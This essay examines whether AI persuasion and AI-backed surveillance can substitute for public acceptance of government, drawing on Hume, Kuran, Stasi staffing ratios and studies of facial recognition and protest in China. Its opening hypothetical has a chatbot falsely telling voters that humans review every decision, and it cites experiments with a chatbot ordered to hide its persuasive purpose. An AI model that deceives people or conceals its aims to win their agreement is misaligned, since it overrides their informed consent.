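Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Suppose a chatbot gets voters to approve an AI-run benefits office in a referendum by falsely telling them that a person will review every decision. The office is legitimate in the descriptive sense for as long as people believe the lie. But they agreed to an office with human review, so they haven't consented to the one they got.

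If the right to rule depends on consent, as Locke thought, the office has no such right. A follower of Raz could reply that the office still has authority if its decisions help people act on reasons they already had, and that the lie was a separate wrong. This reply works better for an office that pays people the correct benefits than for one that decides what they deserve, because people disagree about what anyone deserves and the lie took away their say in it. Even on Raz's view, the office's designers would be taking a risk, because one accurate news report could end the public's belief in the office.

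AI persuasion is harder to judge when it involves no outright lies. An AI might make 37 claims in 14 minutes, all true and all supporting one side. People could in principle inspect each of these reasons, but hardly anyone could check them all in that time, let alone think of what the AI had left out. AI's advantage over the best debaters disappeared when it had to write at their speed, so its influence beyond that of ordinary good argument seems to come from the volume of claims, which makes checking difficult. I think that part of its influence deserves the most suspicion, even when every claim is true.

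There is also a good case that accurate persuasion on a large scale is legitimate. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep their authority. A minister who explains a pension reform on television isn't manipulating anyone, and a chatbot that takes each pensioner through the reform and answers their questions may explain it better. An argument that can properly convince 100 people in a town hall doesn't seem to become improper when it convinces a million. Such persuasion may also leave people better informed than the slogans and selective statistics of an ordinary campaign would.

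An AI persuasion campaign might lose little of its effect by sticking to accurate claims. A chatbot limited to the debaters' pace still persuaded people about as well as the debaters did, and inventing facts brought no advantage. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so an accuracy rule would mainly hurt people with a bad case. Disclosing the campaign's purpose would reduce its effect more. If disclosure cut the effect of a conversation to 6.3 points and 40% of that lasted, 2.5 points would remain, compared with about 5 without disclosure. The loss might be smaller for an honest campaign, because participants in the disclosure experiment also learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose.

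Accuracy and openness wouldn't be enough if people could not refuse the conversation. A government might send the same truthful chatbot back every month to everyone who still objected to a reform. Some would eventually find its arguments convincing. Others would only acquiesce, saying yes to make it stop.

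## Whether AI-backed force can replace acceptance

Rulers who can neither persuade the public nor wait for it may try to frighten it into obeying. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), thought fear alone could never be enough. The governed always outnumber their governors and could overpower them, so government rests "on opinion only". Even a sultan of Egypt who could drive his unarmed subjects like animals had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

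Hume's "opinion" covers more than legitimacy. It includes the belief that a government has a right to power, but also the belief that the government is useful, or at least no worse than any other that could easily replace it. A guard who despises the regime but can't think of a better one still has a reason to serve it. So Hume's argument shows only that rulers need their enforcers to have some reason to keep serving.

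Hume treats fear as secondary to opinion as a source of a ruler's power. A tyrant's own strength reaches only "a small way", and his further power depends on what people think of him or on what they presume others think. Each subject obeys partly because he expects everyone else to. AI could weaken Hume's argument, because a machine can enforce a ruler's orders without holding any opinion of him, and a single ruler with enough machines could extend his force much further.

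### How many people it takes to watch a country

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much labour this kind of rule used to need. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, puts its full-time staff at 91,000 in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. The Stasi also had 189,000 informants. The table applies these ratios and the Soviet KGB's to a country of 340 million, roughly the size of the United States.

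| Organisation | People per member | Members needed for 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi staff, 1989 | 180 | 1.9 million |
| Stasi informants, 1989 | 87 | 3.9 million |
| Stasi staff and informants | 59 | 5.8 million |
| KGB staff, 1990 | 595 | 570,000 |

The 1.9 million figure is a rough guide. Stasi staff also guarded politicians, checked passports and spied abroad, and the figure leaves out the ordinary police and the army. The Stasi's ratio was also one very thorough regime's choice rather than a requirement, since the KGB managed with less than a third as many staff per head.

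The Stasi also had to make sure its own people were reliable. Gieseke writes in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* that the Stasi applied its strict political standards to every employee, from the kitchen help to the minister. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* lists a mixture of motives among informants, from conviction and self-importance to hope of advancement and fear of reprisals.

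AI dramatically cuts the labour that surveillance needs, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, nearly twice the population of East Germany.

Even if an AI system flags people for a government, officers still have to visit them. Suppose the system flags one person in a thousand each year, and two officers spend a week questioning each of them. A country of 340 million would have 340,000 cases a year, which about 15,000 officers could handle. If one person in ten openly defied the government, the same work would take 1.5 million officers. AI therefore saves the most labour when very few people resist, and the ruler needs many people again if resistance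 spreads, unless machines can also make the arrests.

### What facial recognition did to protest in China

Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with the facial-recognition purchases they found among nearly 3 million government contracts. Police forces bought more of it in the quarter after local unrest. This makes a simple comparison useless, since the places with the most AI are also the ones where trouble was most likely, so the researchers used the weather instead:

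1. They took 18 daily measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and combined them with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. From these they predicted how much unrest each prefecture, a large local district, would have.
2. They then checked whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

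An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial-recognition AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. An equal increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks also made no difference, so the result doesn't simply reflect better-run or more modern districts. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

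The main estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Unlike the weather, the AI purchases weren't random, so a district that bought AI may also have tightened control in ways the data don't record. The method also measures only the unrest that a change in the weather could bring about, which is probably not the kind that topples governments. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

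*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports their main finding with different data. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of it a few streets away. The researchers think facial recognition works by letting the police reach organisers before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, though, and could partly reflect which cities chose to buy the technology.

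Both studies count protests, which doesn't show whether people who stay quiet accept the situation or merely acquiesce. Surveillance may create a little real acceptance by making streets safer. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that crime fell more steeply in Chinese cities with denser camera networks.

### Ten people and a protest

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions surprise nearly everyone and yet look inevitable afterwards. His answer was that people who hate a government pretend in public to support it because honesty is dangerous, which he called preference falsification. Each of them sees only the others' pretence, so they all overestimate the government's support. Kuran applied this theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*.

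In Kuran's model everyone has a threshold, the number of other people who must already be protesting before they join in. Take ten people with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first person protests whatever anyone else does. The others will join only if at least two people are already protesting, so the protest stops at one. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has an infuriating day at a government office, and her threshold drops to 1. She joins, and two protesters are enough for the other person with a threshold of 2. Three are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten are protesting.

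The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. A pollster would have noticed nothing, because until that day nine of the ten were praising the government. Early protesters also show others how widespread the discontent is and how the state responds to it, as Slee (2012) explains in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*.

East Germany's collapse looks like such a cascade. Jedlitschka thinks the regime's power depended on the myth that the Stasi was everywhere, and the Stasi lost that power in less than four months. Parliament renamed it on 17 November 1989, citizens occupied its offices, and the government had to dissolve it in January. The Soviet Union's refusal to intervene also mattered a great deal. Kuran's model can accommodate this, since a smaller risk of Soviet intervention lowers everybody's threshold. But the model is hard to refute, because nobody can observe thresholds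 beforehand and it can accommodate almost any cause after the event.

Soldiers and police also seem to have a point at which they stop obeying. In Romania in December 1989, the army and, to a lesser degree, the secret police fired on crowds reluctantly and stopped once they realised the regime was finished, according to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*. This fits Hume's point that rulers depend on the willing support of their guards. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, Truex raises the worry that AI would end this dependence, but the few people in control of an automated force could still change sides and take the whole force with them.

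### Preventing a cascade or hiding it

Surveillance can interrupt the ten-person protest in two ways. It can frighten everybody enough to raise each threshold by one, so that even the boldest person waits for someone else to start and nobody does. It can also help the police detain the boldest person before he leaves home. The other nine would still have thresholds of 1 to 9, so a visitor from another town who protested for ten minutes would set off protests by all nine.

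The second method, stopping protesters without changing anyone's opinion, has to work every time. It can prevent one cascade of protest after another, but the ruler can't tell how close the next one is, because people on the verge of protest look just like contented ones.

The Chinese firm Dahua offered cameras that recognise a banner and alert the police, according to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*. Police might want such cameras because of protests like the one in Beijing in 2022, when a man named Peng hung two banners against the government's COVID policy on a bridge. His protest helped set off China's largest street demonstrations since 1989, even though China is one of the most closely watched countries in the world.

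Police then used phone tracking, censorship and facial recognition to end the demonstrations. The Record's *China's tech weapons roll in to quell demonstrations, identify protesters* calls these tools just as effective as the tanks of 1989. But the government also dropped most of its COVID restrictions within weeks, so some protesters may have gone home because they had won. The case suggests that surveillance can contain a cascade after it starts, and that even a government with extensive surveillance may prefer to give way.

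Governments and protesters adapt to each other. Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025) notes that digital tools help citizens organise and help the police track them. Governments use surveillance to make visible protest riskier for individuals, as oiip's *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026) describes, and protesters respond by hiding their identities. Neither side's advantage is likely to be permanent, although a government can usually buy more computing power than its opponents.

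### The authoritarian data problem

A ruler would be much safer if AI could tell which of those nine quiet people were pretending, but fear makes this difficult. Imagine that 300 people in a town of 1,000 oppose a new tax. If they all say so, an AI system has 300 examples of opponents to learn from. If 290 of them praise the tax out of fear, it has only ten, and about 29% of the people who seem to support the tax oppose it.

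The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* and tests it on censorship in China. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints the results. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI decided what to censor. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people say what they really think and their words no longer resemble the training data. More data did not easily solve the problem.

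AI censorship still has uses despite this weakness. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo use it to scan text, pictures and video in real time, and that it has helped them move from deleting posts to blocking them in advance. The weakness matters most for a ruler who relies on AI to warn of a revolt, because the system is least reliable when the danger is greatest.

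Repressive governments can get around part of the problem by using data and AI models from free societies, where people complain openly. Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that data from democracies help train AI that autocracies use for repression. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes users, apparently close to a state, who had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media before OpenAI banned them. Their promotional material linked the tool to Chinese embassies. A model trained on millions of frank complaints may also recognise guarded ones. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism could poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data aren't enough by themselves, but his experiment doesn't settle how well the newest language models would do.

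Phone locations and payments are also harder to fake than opinions. They show whom someone meets and what she buys, but not what she would do if a crowd gathered outside her home, which she may not know herself.

### Whether the costs matter if AI does the work

Fear also distorts what officials tell their superiors. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials will manipulate figures that affect their careers, and that machine learning can't fix this political problem. If a governor reports a good harvest every year, even when the crop fails, a ministry AI trained on those reports will predict good harvests every year.

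Automation could make repression easier in two ways. First, AI could replace governors, who may lie to get promoted, and draw on direct measurements instead. Satellites can estimate a harvest, and meters can record how much power a factory uses. Second, frightened workers hide their mistakes, but the information they withhold would matter less to a ruler if machines did most of the work.

AI-backed force would not solve the problem of missing information when that information is about people's own lives. An automated pension office might have a fault that underpays widows. If the widows are afraid to complain, the office will go on underpaying them, and its records will show that everybody is satisfied. A new institution usually has many such faults, so a government that silences complaints loses the easiest way of finding them. The loss is smaller for a tax, since the treasury can count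 the money without hearing from taxpayers. If a ruler cares only about revenue and order, he may lose little by ruling through fear, apart from warning of a revolt.

### How long the system would take to build

The Stasi grew for almost four decades, with its largest surge in the 1970s. Camera networks also take time to build. Fortune (2020) reports that officials in Xiqiao, a district of about 300,000 people in southern China, had installed more than 1,700 cameras since 2006, including over 300 with facial recognition. That is about one camera for every 176 people after 14 years. Other places have many more cameras per person, and Time reports one for every 5.9 people in the city of Chongqing.

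Adding AI to existing cameras is quicker than connecting the parts of a surveillance system. Chinese police forces increased their purchases within three months of local unrest, but ChinaFile, after studying some 76,000 procurement notices, judged the coordination of China's millions of cameras and other devices "partial at best". A country with many cameras, digital records and smartphones might plausibly build a working system in a year or two, while one that had to install everything would probably need a decade.

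If winning acceptance takes six years, as in the ten-year reform, a government that could build its surveillance in one year would save about five years by coercing people instead, provided the reform needed only frightened compliance. A government that needed ten years to build it would finish later than if it had won people over.

The government would still need willing helpers. In data from Beraja and colleagues, Chinese police signed 28,023 contracts with 1,095 facial-recognition firms. In a democracy, judges would also have to allow the searches. Any of these helpers could refuse, but the prospect of less crime gives them a good reason to agree.

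Once the parts of a surveillance system exist, a later government can use them for other purposes. Karpa calls this a ratchet effect, because surveillance systems are hard to dismantle and can outlast the administration that built them. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier, 2026) cites a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of AI to watch immigrants, but also journalists, protesters and dissidents. Citizens of a democracy could therefore consent to most of the system years before a government used it to rule without their consent.

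### Faster change or safer rulers

Force can hasten institutional change, as when Chile's military government imposed market reforms long before voters could approve them. But the Chilean generals wanted to change the economy, whereas East Germany, with a far larger surveillance force per head than the Soviet Union, kept its planned economy until communist rule ended. Poland's communist governments also had a secret police, yet they couldn't carry through their price rises.

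The evidence on AI is about holding on to power. Two studies found that Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest and that fewer protests followed, but neither shows that any reform went faster. Safer rulers may even reform less, since they no longer have to make the kind of concessions that European elites once made to prevent riots and strikes.

But repression could speed up the development of the technology. Two years after winning their first police contract from a district with recent unrest, Chinese facial-recognition firms had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Much of an autocracy's economy could then change quickly under AI while its political institutions stayed the same.
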